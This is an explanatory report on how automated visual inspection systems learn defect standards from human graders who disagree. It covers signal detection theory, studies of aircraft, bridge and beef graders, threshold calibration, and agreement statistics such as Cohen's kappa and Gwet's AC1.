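# Automated inspection when human graders disagree about what counts as a defect

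## How does an automated inspector learn what a defect is?

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to judge whether an item is acceptable, or which quality class it belongs to. Factories use it to inspect springs, aircraft glass, roofing and painted metal. Related systems grade beef carcasses, look for particles in injectable medicines, and rate cracks in bridges or damage to buildings. People did this work before machines did, and in many places they still do. This report calls them all "graders", though their job titles include inspector, operator and quality controller. Machines learn what counts as a defect from graders, directly or indirectly, and graders often disagree.

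Human graders also make mistakes. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) puts the error rate for most inspection tasks at 20 to 30 percent, a figure that goes back to research from 1975. Rates near one in a thousand are found in very simple accept-or-reject tasks. But an error rate assumes there is a right answer. There is one for a missing screw, but with a faint scratch on a painted door, it is less clear that anything beyond the graders' own judgment could settle whether it is a defect.

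### Finding a mark and calling it a defect

See and colleagues single out search and decision as the hard steps in inspection. Search means getting the mark into view and noticing it, and decision means judging whether it is bad enough to reject the item. Better lighting helps a grader who overlooks a scratch in poor light, but it won't settle a disagreement between graders who both see the scratch and differ on whether it is acceptable. See and colleagues observe that when a machine takes over the search, any problems with the human decision become more prominent.

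Klein (2026), in *Automated Visual Inspection*, gives a case from roofing. Asphalt shingles are uneven by design, so a rough patch may be ordinary texture, while a patch that looks much the same but comes from lost granules or a blister has to go. A detector that responds to contrast will find both. (Klein works for a vendor of inspection systems, but the shingle problem does not depend on anybody's sales figures.)

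Some engineers build the two steps as separate pieces of software. In *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026), a trained detector finds marks on a machined component, and the software then applies rules to each mark's type, position and size. The engineers took these rules from existing quality standards. The drawings give limits in millimeters, so the engineers photographed a precision target to convert them to pixels. Under one rule, marks that are individually small enough to accept all count toward rejecting the component if more than five of them appear in one frame.

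### The line on paper and the line in use

The *written standard* is the text, drawings or reference photographs that define a defect. For example, *QUALICOAT Specifications 2023* (Bellot, 2023), which covers painted aluminum for buildings, forbids any scratch that goes through to the metal on the "significant surface", which the customer defines. A viewer standing 3 meters away and looking at an oblique angle of about 60 degrees must also be unable to see any runs, blisters, craters, pinholes or scratches, "or any other unacceptable flaws". This standard is more careful than most because it fixes the viewing distance and angle, but it still relies on the viewer's eyesight, and its last phrase is circular.

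Graders fill the gap with a *working standard*, the line they draw in practice. Klein points out that much of it exists only in the experience of inspectors and engineers, who know why the same mark passes on one product and fails on another. Firms try to define it with a *limit sample*, a physical part or photograph that shows the worst acceptable condition. Graders must still judge whether a scratch is worse than a differently shaped one on the sample.

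Suppose a manual forbids "visible scratches" on painted panels without further detail. Five competent graders follow this written standard, but each applies a different working standard, rejecting panels when a scratch reaches 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 mm respectively. All five pass a 1 mm scratch and reject a 9 mm one. Scratches from 2 mm to just under 8 mm are *contested items*, meaning that competent graders give different verdicts on them. Three of the five reject a 4.5 mm scratch, and four reject a 6 mm one.

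An inspection can go wrong by passing a defective item, called an *escape*, or by failing an acceptable one, called a *false reject*. Both terms assume a standard for what counts as a defect. Three of the graders will call the 4.5 mm panel an escape if it passes, and the other two will call it a false reject if it fails.

Now the firm photographs a few thousand panels, collects the five graders' verdicts and trains a machine on them. The machine might apply the graders' median limit of 4 mm, their average of 4.4 mm, the strictest limit, the most lenient, or some other limit that none of the five uses. The verdicts alone don't determine which, because they go through several steps before the machine passes or fails a panel.

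### One spring through the pipeline

*Production-Ready End-to-End Visual Quality Inspection for Defect Detection on Surfaces*, by Trampert, Masiak and colleagues, describes the full process of inspecting clutch springs for commercial vehicles at ZF Friedrichshafen, a German maker of vehicle parts. A robot places each spring under a camera dome, which photographs both sides under flashes from different angles so that shallow damage stands out. The lighting therefore helps set the standard, since a mark it does not reveal cannot be counted as a defect.

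To create training labels, an operator marks a suspicious area on the screen, the software cuts it into small square patches, and the operator classifies each patch as OK or NOK ("not OK"). The engineers write that the labels have to represent "the truth as defined by quality assurance". Several experts judge the patches independently, and ZF keeps a patch only if they all agree. This is meant to keep out careless labels, because even a few can spoil a model, but it also removes every patch the experts disagree about. The remaining set held 15,600 good patches and 3,665 bad ones.

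A neural network learns from the labels to give each new patch a score, which rises with the patch's resemblance to patches that people called bad. Somebody then has to choose a *decision threshold*, the score above which the machine rejects a patch. At ZF, a fast network first flags suspicious patches liberally, and slower, more accurate networks check those areas again. Another setting determines how many bad patches fail a spring. The engineers may require only one, or as many as five within a defined area, so a spring with three bad patches can pass or fail depending on that setting, even with the same photographs and scores.

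On a test set of 298 good and 88 bad springs, neither the older image-processing system nor the new one let a bad spring through, and the new one cut the error rate from 27 to 3.1 percent. Over 9,020 springs in regular production, false rejects fell from 16.83 to 2.80 percent, and ZF shut the old system down. Quality assurance had approved the test set, so the 88 springs were bad by its standard, and a stricter buyer might have counted more.

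How does one choose a threshold in a principled way? Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, does it with good parts alone. Score *m* good parts and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Choose the false-reject rate *α* that the factory can live with, and the risk *δ* of ending up with a worse one. The threshold is then the score at the lowest rank *r* for which

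$$\Pr\{\mathrm{Binomial}(m,\alpha)\ge m-r+1\}\ge 1-\delta .$$

With 150 good parts, a tolerance of 10 percent and 95 percent confidence, *r* is 142, so eight of the 150 parts score above the threshold. Eight is few enough because, if 10 percent of all good parts really scored that high, about 97 percent of samples of 150 would have nine or more above the threshold. A stricter tolerance needs more parts, at least 299 for a limit of 1 percent. These calculations assume that future good parts resemble the ones in the sample.

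The formula contains no term for defects, so it doesn't limit how many escape. Deng tested three detectors on photographs of real production defects under three kinds of lighting and imaging. False rejects stayed between 4.8 and 6.8 percent, but the share of small, point-like defects detected ranged from 8.9 to 70.7 percent. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.974, which means that a randomly chosen defective image scored higher than a randomly chosen good one about 97 percent of the time, yet it still missed about three in ten of the point-like defects. Its detection rate varied from 45.5 to 87.9 percent depending on how Deng split the data. Anyone who sets a tolerance of 10 percent or 1 percent is therefore also choosing how many defects escape, perhaps without knowing it. The right choice depends on the product. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial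 Classification Problems* (2026) contrasts a missed paint bubble, which may annoy a customer, with missed bacteria in food, which may send a customer to the hospital.

### Three sources for the standard

ZF's machine learned its standard from graders' labels, a method called supervised learning. The model receives pictures and verdicts but no limit in millimeters, so it has to infer one from where the verdicts change from pass to fail. If two graders label similar scratches differently, the model gets contradictory examples in the region where the limit lies. The method also needs a supply of defects, and a good factory produces few. Hofmann, Scheck and colleagues (2025) note in *PB-IAD* that defective parts can be as rare as one in a million.

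That scarcity is the main reason for training on good parts only. The model learns what acceptable items usually look like and gives a high score to anything unusual. Several of Deng's detectors store numerical descriptions of small patches from good parts and measure how far each new patch is from its nearest stored neighbor. No one has to define or label a defect, but someone has to decide which parts count as good, and that decision sets the standard. A panel with a 6 mm scratch counts as normal if the grader who passed it was the one with the 8 mm limit. Saito, Kamiya and Hotta (2026) tested this dependence in *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity*. They took a class of defect, such as broken wire grids, from a public collection of product photographs, moved half the pictures into the "normal" training set, and tested whether models would now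 accept the other half. Detectors tend to keep giving high scores to small scratches and dust even when the training set includes them as normal, because such marks are rare there. Saito and colleagues therefore pasted the high-scoring regions into more training images until they were no longer rare. This beat the best existing method by only about half a percentage point on their measure. The difficulty seems to me built into the approach, because it measures rarity, and rare marks may be harmless and common ones unacceptable.

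The third source is a set of written criteria for a general vision-language model, which is trained on pictures and text together and can answer questions about an image. Hofmann and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 photographs of stripped electrical wires, some with cut or pulled strands. When told only to distinguish anomalous wires from normal ones, it caught 46.1 percent of the defective wires. Changing only the wording of the prompt raised that to 63.5 percent with a description of the setting and 78.4 percent with an expert's criteria, and the model never rejected a good wire. In another test, on the force curves of a crimping machine, one value lay below all three good reference samples. The model classed the difference as minor and passed the part, but failed it when given a rule about values outside the reference range. Example photographs can also change which parts the model accepts. When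 the prompt included photographs of defective wires, the model passed a wire with one slightly separated strand because the flaw was less pronounced than in the examples, in effect treating a picture of a flagrant defect as a limit sample.

Written criteria always leave something out, and the model's training fills the gap. A model given the words "no visible scratches" has the same information the five graders had, and the manual doesn't specify the scratch length at which it should start to reject items, so that length has to come from elsewhere. *IndusAgent* (2026) builds this reliance on training into its prompt, which has a model use general industrial knowledge to describe the expected defect-free product and its plausible variation. Written criteria don't remove the need for a threshold either. In *Beyond CLIP* (2026), the model reads descriptions of good and defective appearance and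 returns a probability that the item is defective, which still needs a cutoff for rejection.

Such models describe defects better than they tell good items from bad. On MMAD, a benchmark of questions about industrial images, *InspectorGPT* (2026) reports that a specialized model was 88.25 percent accurate on defect analysis but 73.90 percent accurate on whether an item was anomalous. *AD-Copilot* (2026) found a similar weakness in a model that beat ordinary human evaluators on average. Because these models are specialized, their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest general models can now do. The scores also do not distinguish marks the model missed from marks it found but judged differently from the benchmark's labels.

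### Who has a stake in the line

Moving the scratch limit from 8 mm to 2 mm shifts costs from one party to another. The producer pays for false rejects in scrap, rework and labor; at ZF, operators had to re-inspect by hand every spring the old system flagged. The buyer receives the defective parts that inspection misses. Klein writes that when one firm passes what another would fail, the results include returns, delays and disputes between suppliers. End users bear any harm a defect causes, but they seldom take part in setting the threshold. Where safety or fair trade is at issue, as with medicines and meat, a regulator has to answer for the standard and decide whether a machine may apply it.

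Automation also affects the graders. See and colleagues warn that it can turn an active inspector into a passive monitor whose attention lapses, and that unrealistic criteria damage inspectors' motivation. Klein is more hopeful and expects graders to spend their time on uncertain cases and on defining what counts as a defect. On the paint line, a machine that rejected scratches of 4 mm or more would pass some that the strictest grader rejects and reject some that the most lenient grader passes, and neither would have agreed to the limit.

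## Why do competent graders disagree?

The five graders on the paint line disagreed only because their limits differed. Graders in a working plant also overlook marks, interpret the same manual differently, feel pressure from a waiting line or an annoyed customer, and contradict their own earlier verdicts. The remedies for these problems differ, but the inspection record looks the same in every case, with one "pass" and one "fail" for the same panel.

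### Marks that graders never notice

In the 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had twelve experienced airline inspectors carry out ten tasks at a research hangar that housed a Boeing 737. In one task, they looked for cracks growing from under rivet heads in metal panels. For the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), researchers used videotapes of the inspectors to separate misses where the inspector moved past a cracked rivet without noticing anything from those where the inspector stopped at the rivet and decided it was harmless.

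The eleven inspectors with usable tapes noticed only 44 to 69 percent of the cracks, and their judgments of what they noticed varied far more. Two reported every crack they noticed and never called a good rivet cracked. A third reported a crack at every rivet they noticed, good or bad, and a fourth dismissed more than half of the real cracks they noticed. The chance of catching a crack is the chance of noticing it times the chance of then judging it correctly. One of the two inspectors who made no errors of judgment noticed 48 percent of the cracks and so caught 48 percent, slightly fewer than a colleague who noticed 69 percent and judged 73 percent of those correctly.

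Bridge inspectors are worse at finding small defects. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) tested 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies on ten tasks at seven bridges. On one bridge, all 42 inspectors who did the task noted the failing paint, but only two noted a defect the researchers had planted, a missing rivet head. On another bridge, inspectors found weld cracks 3.9 percent of the time. Inspectors who found a crack tended to stand closer to the welds and vary their viewing angle. They also inspected fewer bridges a year than average.

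Graders also differ in eyesight, which can't be taught as these habits can. When the FAA had 24 aircraft inspectors and maintenance workers inspect the same riveted panels, those who scored higher on a peripheral vision test tended to find more cracks (a correlation of about 0.6).

### Skill and strictness

Two graders who notice the same mark can still disagree because one is worse at telling good parts from bad or because one is quicker to reject. Signal detection theory measures these two differences separately. According to See and colleagues, it is one of the two theories that inspection researchers use most, along with a theory of visual search.

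We can model a grader's impression of how bad a part is as a number *x*. This number varies even among good parts, because texture, lighting and the grader's own state affect it. We assume that *x* follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for good parts, and a curve of the same shape but with a higher mean for defective parts. The distance between the two means is the grader's *sensitivity*, written *d′*. A grader with a *d′* of 0 is guessing. Even at a *d′* of 2, the curves overlap, so some good parts look worse than some defective ones.

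The grader rejects any part whose *x* exceeds a *criterion*, *k*. This gives

$$\text{false reject rate}=1-\Phi(k),\qquad \text{detection rate}=1-\Phi(k-d')$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Lowering *k* catches more defects and also rejects more good parts. Only a larger *d′* can improve one rate without hurting the other.

Two graders who both have a *d′* of 2 can still disagree because they set *k* differently. A strict grader who sets *k* at 0.5, half a standard deviation above the mean of the good parts, catches 93 percent of defects and rejects 31 percent of good parts. A lenient one who sets it at 1.5 catches 69 percent and rejects 7 percent. A manager who looked only at escapes would retrain the lenient grader, and one who looked only at scrap would retrain the strict one, although the two are equally skilled. Even if every part gave both graders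 the same impression, they would disagree whenever *x* fell between 0.5 and 1.5, which happens with 24 percent of good parts and the same share of defective ones.

Which policy is better depends on costs. If a share *p* of parts is defective, a false reject costs *C_r* and an escape costs *C_e*, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

$$k=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{(1-p)\,C_r}{p\,C_e}.$$

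If one part in ten is defective, the strict grader's criterion is right when an escape costs about 24 times as much as a false reject, and the lenient grader's is right when an escape costs about 3 times as much. Graders can't learn which ratio to use by inspecting more parts, and a producer and a buyer may well choose different ratios.

### Inspectors of nuclear weapons parts

The same equations also give *d′* and *k* from a grader's error rates. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015), 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons plants inspected 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, a little above the industry average of 80 percent, but also 35 percent of the acceptable ones. This pattern is unusual because inspectors more often err by missing defects.

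These rates imply a *d′* of about 1.4 and a criterion of about 0.4, on the strict side of the midpoint between the two curves. If the inspectors had relaxed the criterion until they rejected 20 percent of good parts, they would have caught about 72 percent of the defects. Such strictness is understandable in people who inspect parts for nuclear weapons. But the figures are only a rough summary, because pooling people who have different criteria makes the group look less sensitive than its typical member. Accuracy also varied with the kind of defect. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a progress report on the experiment, gave preliminary figures ranging from about 10 to 90 percent.

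The inspectors had trained to 90 percent accuracy before they began, but in the test they judged only 85 percent of bad parts and 65 percent of good ones correctly, so the training did not fully carry over. See also had a second inspector re-examine parts that the first had judged with low or medium confidence, and found that this was neither an effective nor an efficient way to raise accuracy. One possible reason is that a grader who applies an unusual limit may do so with complete confidence.

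Signal detection theory has an important weakness for contested items, because a detection rate, like an escape, depends on whose standard defines a defect. If the paint line's strictest grader sorted the test panels, the most lenient grader would appear to miss most of the defects, despite seeing every one. Measured sensitivity can be misleading for the same reason. A grader who judges scratches by depth will get a low *d′* and look unskilled when tested on panels that someone else sorted by scratch length.

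### What the written standard leaves open

Routine bridge inspection shows what happens when the written standard is vague. American inspectors rate the condition of each main part of a bridge (the deck, the superstructure and the substructure) on a national scale from 0 to 9, and the ratings affect how federal repair money is shared out. In the routine tasks of *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I*, inspectors together gave each part between four and five different ratings on average. Only one rating per part can be correct, so even if the most common rating was always correct, 48 percent of the ratings were wrong. In fact, 58 percent differed from the researchers' reference ratings.

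The researchers suspected that inspectors had trouble matching the deterioration they saw to the wording of the scale. If so, some of the disagreement came from interpreting ambiguous wording differently. Inspectors also seem to have applied different criteria, because those who rated one part of a bridge higher than the reference tended to rate the other parts higher too. An inspector's experience, general education and engineering license had little to do with the ratings. Eyesight, lighting, feeling rushed and fear of traffic were more strongly related to them, but the study examined many factors with only 49 inspectors, so some of these relationships may be due to chance.

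Instructions can also leave open what a grader should report. One frame on the FAA's aircraft had cracked all the way through, and all twelve inspectors reported it. Only three reported a separate crack, three-quarters of an inch long and plainly visible, about five inches above the break. At least one of the others moved on after remarking that the entire frame would need splicing anyway. Nine inspectors failed if the job was to list every crack, but none did if it was to list every frame that needed repair.

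### Money and haste

Beef graders have reasons to favor one grade over another. A US Department of Agriculture (USDA) grader looks at a carcass for a few seconds and assigns a quality grade, which depends mainly on the *marbling score*, the department's measure of flecks of fat in the meat. Each degree of marbling spans 100 units. Select starts at 300, Choice at 400 and Prime at 700.

Jang, Ishdorj and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Existence of Grader Bias in Beef Grading*, compared the graders' calls with camera scores for 18,080 carcasses from two large Midwestern plants. They estimated the cutoffs that would make the graders' actual calls most probable, given the camera scores and some random error. Over the whole period, Choice in effect started at 350 and Prime at 790. Graders called Choice on about two-thirds of the carcasses that the camera placed in Select. The cutoffs also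 moved from year to year (Jang and colleagues number the degrees one higher, so their 5.0 is 400 here):

| | Average camera score | Select starts at | Choice starts at | Prime starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDA standard | – | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| 2005 | 353 | 94 | 287 | 802 |
| 2006 | 379 | 128 | 299 | 821 |
| 2007 | 430 | 254 | 388 | 754 |
| 2008 | 477 | 280 | 397 | 753 |

Jang and colleagues suggest that graders favor the middle grades because they cause the least trouble. When a producer sells cattle by grade, Choice carries no premium or discount, while in those years Prime earned about $15 more per hundred pounds and Select about $10 less. Packing plants employ "taggers" who look for miscalled carcasses and ask for a regrade, which may make graders more generous. Haste may also make them more generous. In summer, when the plants in the sample were busy, Choice started at 332, compared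 with 381 in winter, though the winter figure comes from only 650 carcasses.

These motives are plausible, but Jang and colleagues inferred them from timing and didn't test them. A change in the cameras is another possible explanation. Between 2005 and 2008, the average camera score rose by 124 points and the graders' cutoff for Choice rose by 110. If the cameras had begun to give the same carcass a higher score, graders whose standards hadn't changed would seem to have become stricter by about that much. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the cameras could be wrong, and some of the data predate the USDA's approval of camera grading in 2006. A change in the cameras would not explain why the cutoff for Prime fell, but that estimate is the least reliable because graders called only 395 carcasses Prime.

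Random error in the cameras would also make graders seem to favor the middle grades more than they do. An extremely high camera score is probably too high, so a grader who saw the true marbling and called Choice would look reluctant to call Prime. Camera error can't explain the generous cutoff for Choice, because that cutoff is close to the average score, where the distortion is small.

Too little time leads graders to miss defects, and too much leads them to raise false alarms, according to See and colleagues. A factory that speeds up its line may therefore change the standard its graders apply without intending to.

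### The same grader, twice

Graders can also disagree with themselves. Research going back to the 1950s, which See summarized in the 2014 progress report, shows that an inspector does not detect the same defects consistently over time.

A grader's consistency depends on where the spread in the bell curves comes from. If it comes entirely from differences between parts, the strict grader with a *d′* of 2 will always give the same part the same verdict. If it comes entirely from fluctuations in the grader's own impressions, that grader will reverse the verdict on 43 percent of good parts when inspecting them a second time. In both cases the grader rejects 93 percent of defective parts and 31 percent of good ones, so one round of inspection isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

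Showing graders the same parts again can help explain why they disagree. It takes little effort, but few people do it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported retesting their data annotators. If two graders each repeat their own verdicts and still differ, carelessness is an unlikely cause. They may hold different standards, or one of them may consistently overlook certain marks. Pointing to the mark and asking again should show which. A grader who answers "I hadn't seen that" overlooked it, while one who answers "yes, that's fine" has a different standard.

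### Is there a defect, or where does it end?

Two papers from 2026 appear to conflict over what graders disagree about. Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues (2026) assembled 12,896 photographs of European infrastructure for *Cracks in the Foundation*, mostly of concrete bridges, with each defect outlined. Early on, they had several non-experts label the same images independently. Agreement was low, at 25 percent for "recognition quality" and 68 percent for "segmentation quality". Recognition quality usually measures how far two people mark the same defects, and segmentation quality measures how well their outlines of those shared defects overlap. If two annotators each outlined eight defects and had two in common, recognition quality would be 25 percent. Farronato and colleagues conclude that the non-experts disagreed mainly about whether a defect was present.

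Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) write in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* that experts may agree that a defect is present and where it is, yet differ on its precise boundary. The paper describes AnnoMate and MicroSentryAI, two programs for outlining defects in manufactured parts and reviewing a machine's suggestions. The point about boundaries is an observation from practice, and they report no agreement figures for it. Their own photographs of reflective metal parts are labelled good or reject but have no outlines.

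Farronato and colleagues favor expertise as the explanation for the contrast. They gave up on independent labeling by non-experts and hired an outside firm, which worked from written guidelines. Reviewers trained by civil engineers then checked a tenth of each batch. Eight of the 15 batches failed the first check, with up to 49 percent false positives and 42 percent false negatives. After correction, these rates averaged about 3 and 4 percent, respectively. This shows that trained reviewers can bring labels into line with a common standard, but not that experts working alone would agree, because the reviewers belonged to one team and started from outlines someone else had drawn.

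Other evidence suggests that expertise explains only part of the disagreement. The bridge inspectors were professionals, but very few reported the weld cracks. In *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection of Aircraft Engine Blades*, a study with 50 participants, accuracy depended on how clean the blade was and on the type of defect, but expertise made no significant difference.

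Graders also disagree when an image doesn't show clearly whether a defect is present or where it ends. Farronato and colleagues mention dark lines on concrete that remained ambiguous after review because they could be cracks or shadows. An expert has to judge these from the same pixels as a novice. Reviewers also moved boundaries much more for interconnected cracking, which spreads over an area and has no crisp edge, than for single cracks.

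The task probably accounts for much of the rest. Someone who must find every defect in a photograph of some 17 megapixels can miss one, while experts comparing their outlines of a known gouge already agree that it is there. The scoring may also turn disagreements about a defect's boundary into disagreements about its presence. Two outlines usually count as the same defect only if their shared area is more than half of their combined area. For a crack a few pixels wide, a small sideways shift is enough to fail this test, so two graders who marked the same crack can be scored as having found different defects. A study could separate the three explanations by having experts and novices label the same concrete and the same metal, once with the location of each mark given and once without.

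### What training can settle

Harvey and colleagues sort labeling problems by source, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. An *error* means that the annotator didn't follow the instructions. *Ambiguity* means that the instructions are too incomplete to determine the answer. *Impossibility* means that the data don't contain enough information to determine it, as when a line may be a shadow. *Subjectivity* means that the answer depends on the annotator's own values or assumptions. They add *identity* for cases where the wrong kind of annotator did the work, such as a machine answering a question about human preferences.

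Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low agreement as grader error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or inadequate data. Agreement statistics such as kappa can't distinguish between these causes.

Training works best on errors, which include most overlooked marks and careless reversals. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* reports that people find 50 to 80 percent of defective machined products, and that reaching the top of that range takes good lighting and considerable training in defects and planned eye movements. The gains from training can be modest. In the FAA's follow-up experiment, qualified inspectors found 50 percent of the cracks and other maintenance workers found 45 percent. Choosing better people is not an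 easy substitute for training. See and colleagues report that studies of more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners found no test, or group of tests, that explained more than 4 percent of the variation in accuracy.

When graders disagree because the written standard is ambiguous, the standard needs work. For five years Farronato and colleagues passed puzzling images to civil engineers and added each answer to the guidelines as a new example. Limit samples also help, because comparing two marks is easier than judging one alone. Modern Casting's *Better Than Hit or Miss* cites several studies in which inspectors with a good comparison aid consistently did better than those without one. Haste and incentives are for management to address, because even a well-trained grader with a clear manual has only a few seconds per carcass.

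The remaining graders see the same mark and understand the manual, but want different limits. For subjectivity, Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions or a revised set of categories, which would certainly produce agreement. If the paint shop's manual said "reject scratches of 4 mm or more", the five graders could learn to apply it within a morning. They could learn a limit of 2 mm or 8 mm just as quickly, so their agreement would not be evidence that the limit was right.

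## How is disagreement measured, and what do the numbers hide?

The simplest measure of agreement is *percent agreement*, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. On a good production line it is nearly always high, because two graders who pass almost every part will agree on almost all of them, even if they never reject the same one. Statisticians have devised several corrections for this, which can give very different results for the same verdicts.

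### Two graders and a thousand parts

Suppose two graders inspect the same 1,000 parts. Each rejects 20, and they have 10 of those rejects in common.

| | B rejects | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A passes | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

If two graders inspect the same 1,000 parts and each rejects 20, with 10 rejected by both, they agree on 980 parts, or 98 percent. But each grader rejects only 10 of the 20 parts the other rejects, so their agreement on rejects is 50 percent.

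*Cohen's kappa*, which dates from 1960, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here *P_o* is the observed agreement, and *P_e* is the agreement expected if each grader rejected the same share of parts but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. In the example, two random graders would both reject a part with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and both pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98, so *P_e* is 0.9608 and kappa is 0.0192 / 0.0392, or 0.49.

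*Gwet's AC1* keeps the formula but calculates *P_e* differently. If *π* is the share of parts rejected, averaged over the two graders, then for pass-or-fail verdicts

$$P_e=2\pi(1-\pi).$$

With *π* at 0.02, *P_e* is only 0.0392, and AC1 is 0.9408 / 0.9608, or 0.98.

The two results differ so much because defects are rare. Graders who each picked 20 parts at random would disagree on about 39 parts in 1,000. The real graders disagree on 20, about half as many, so kappa is about 0.5. The 970 parts they both passed add little to kappa, because random graders would both pass about 960. Gwet reasons that graders agree by luck only when they guess, and that very lopsided verdicts suggest they seldom guess. AC1 therefore counts nearly all the shared passes as real agreement.

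With defects this rare, kappa is close to the agreement on rejects, and AC1 is close to percent agreement. If the two graders had no rejects in common, percent agreement would still be 96 percent and AC1 would still be 0.96, but kappa would fall to just below zero. A manager who saw only AC1 would not notice that the graders never agreed on a defect.

Kappa can also mislead because it depends on the share of parts rejected. If each grader rejected 500 of the 1,000 parts and they still disagreed on 20, kappa would be 0.96 instead of 0.49. Comparing kappas from two product lines with different defect rates is therefore risky. *Acceptance Sampling with Multiple Inspectors* (Franceschini, Maisano and Mastrogiacomo, 2025) uses Gwet's coefficient because it is less prone to such paradoxes.

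The choice of measure should depend on what someone wants to know. Percent agreement shows how many verdicts would change if the other grader had worked the shift, which is 20 in 1,000. Anyone about to scrap a part based on one grader's verdict needs the agreement on rejects. Kappa measures how well the graders agree on which parts to reject, beyond the agreement their rejection rates alone would produce. AC1 measures overall agreement with a small correction when defects are rare, and gives little information about the defects themselves. If a report includes the four counts in the table, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

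### More graders, more grades

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements alike. That suits pass-or-fail verdicts, but with ordered grades it would be odd to count Select against Prime as no worse than Select against Choice. *Weighted kappa* gives each pair of grades a penalty and compares the total observed penalty with the total that chance would produce:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

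*O_ij* is the share of items that the first grader puts in grade *i* and the second in grade *j*, *E_ij* is the share expected by chance, and *w_ij* is the penalty, which is zero when the grades match. A common choice of penalty is the squared distance between grades, so a two-grade disagreement counts four times as much as a one-grade one. A packing plant might prefer to base the penalty on money, which would give a different kappa for the same verdicts. At the mid-2000s beef prices given earlier, confusing Select with Prime cost about $25 per hundred pounds, two and a half times as much as confusing Select with Choice.

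*Fleiss' kappa* can measure agreement among more than two graders. It averages agreement over all pairs of graders and calculates chance agreement from the pooled share of verdicts in each category. *Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works even when some verdicts are missing, which matters in a plant where not every grader sees every part. When grades are ordered, it can also give more weight to larger disagreements.

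| Statistic | Best suited to | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | two graders, pass/fail or unordered classes | 0.49 |
| Weighted kappa | two graders, ordered grades | 0.49 |
| Fleiss' kappa | several graders, pass/fail or unordered classes | 0.49 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | any number of graders, any scale, missing verdicts | 0.49 |
| Gwet's AC1 | two or more graders, very lopsided verdicts | 0.98 |

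### How factories test their graders

Carmakers and their suppliers use a procedure called *attribute agreement analysis*. Each grader judges the same set of parts several times, in random order and without knowing which part is which. The analyst then compares each grader's repeated verdicts on a part with each other, with the other graders' verdicts, and with a reference verdict. The usual guide is *Measurement Systems Analysis*, a manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body.

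SPC for Excel's *Attribute Gage R&R Studies Part 2* (2010), a software vendor's newsletter, works through the manual's method with three graders, Bob, Tom and Sally. Each judges 30 parts three times. A gauge that measures the actual dimension has already shown that 21 of the parts are good and nine are bad. Bob gives 25 of the 30 parts the same verdict all three times, Tom 26 and Sally 23. All nine verdicts from the three graders match on 22 parts.

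The manual sets limits for three figures. *Effectiveness* is the share of parts that a grader judges correctly every time. The *miss rate* is the share of verdicts on bad parts that accept the part (escapes), and the *false alarm rate* is the share of verdicts on good parts that reject the part (false rejects).

| | Acceptable | Marginal | Unacceptable | Bob | Tom | Sally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
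| Effectiveness | above 90% | 80–90% | below 80% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| Miss rate | below 2% | 2–5% | above 5% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| False alarm rate | below 5% | 5–10% | above 10% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 11.1% |

All three graders miss too many bad parts. The newsletter calls Bob's and Tom's miss rates marginal, but 7.4 percent is over the manual's limit of 5 percent. By the manual's rule of thumb, kappa above 0.75 shows good to excellent agreement and kappa below 0.40 shows poor agreement. Bob's kappa against the reference is 0.87, so he does well on kappa even though he fails on miss rate.

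These limits come from the third edition of the manual and are unchanged in the fourth. They have no theoretical basis, according to the manual, and the final decision is left to people who know what an error would cost the customer. A revision is in preparation. AIAG's *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026) announced a joint manual on process control with the German carmakers' association, the VDA, the second manual the two bodies have harmonized. Quality Magazine reported that AIAG also planned to present updates to a joint measurement manual in 2026.

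Small samples make the limits hard to apply. Nine bad parts, judged three times each, give a grader 27 chances to miss. A single miss is 3.7 percent, so only a grader with a perfect record can meet the 2 percent limit. A perfect record is also weak evidence, because a grader who misses one bad part in ten would have about a 6 percent chance of catching all 27. Even that calculation overstates the evidence, since it treats three judgments of one part as if they were judgments of three different parts. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, make the same point about cracks, noting that four inspectors who each examine the same 100 flaws provide less information than one inspector who examines 400.

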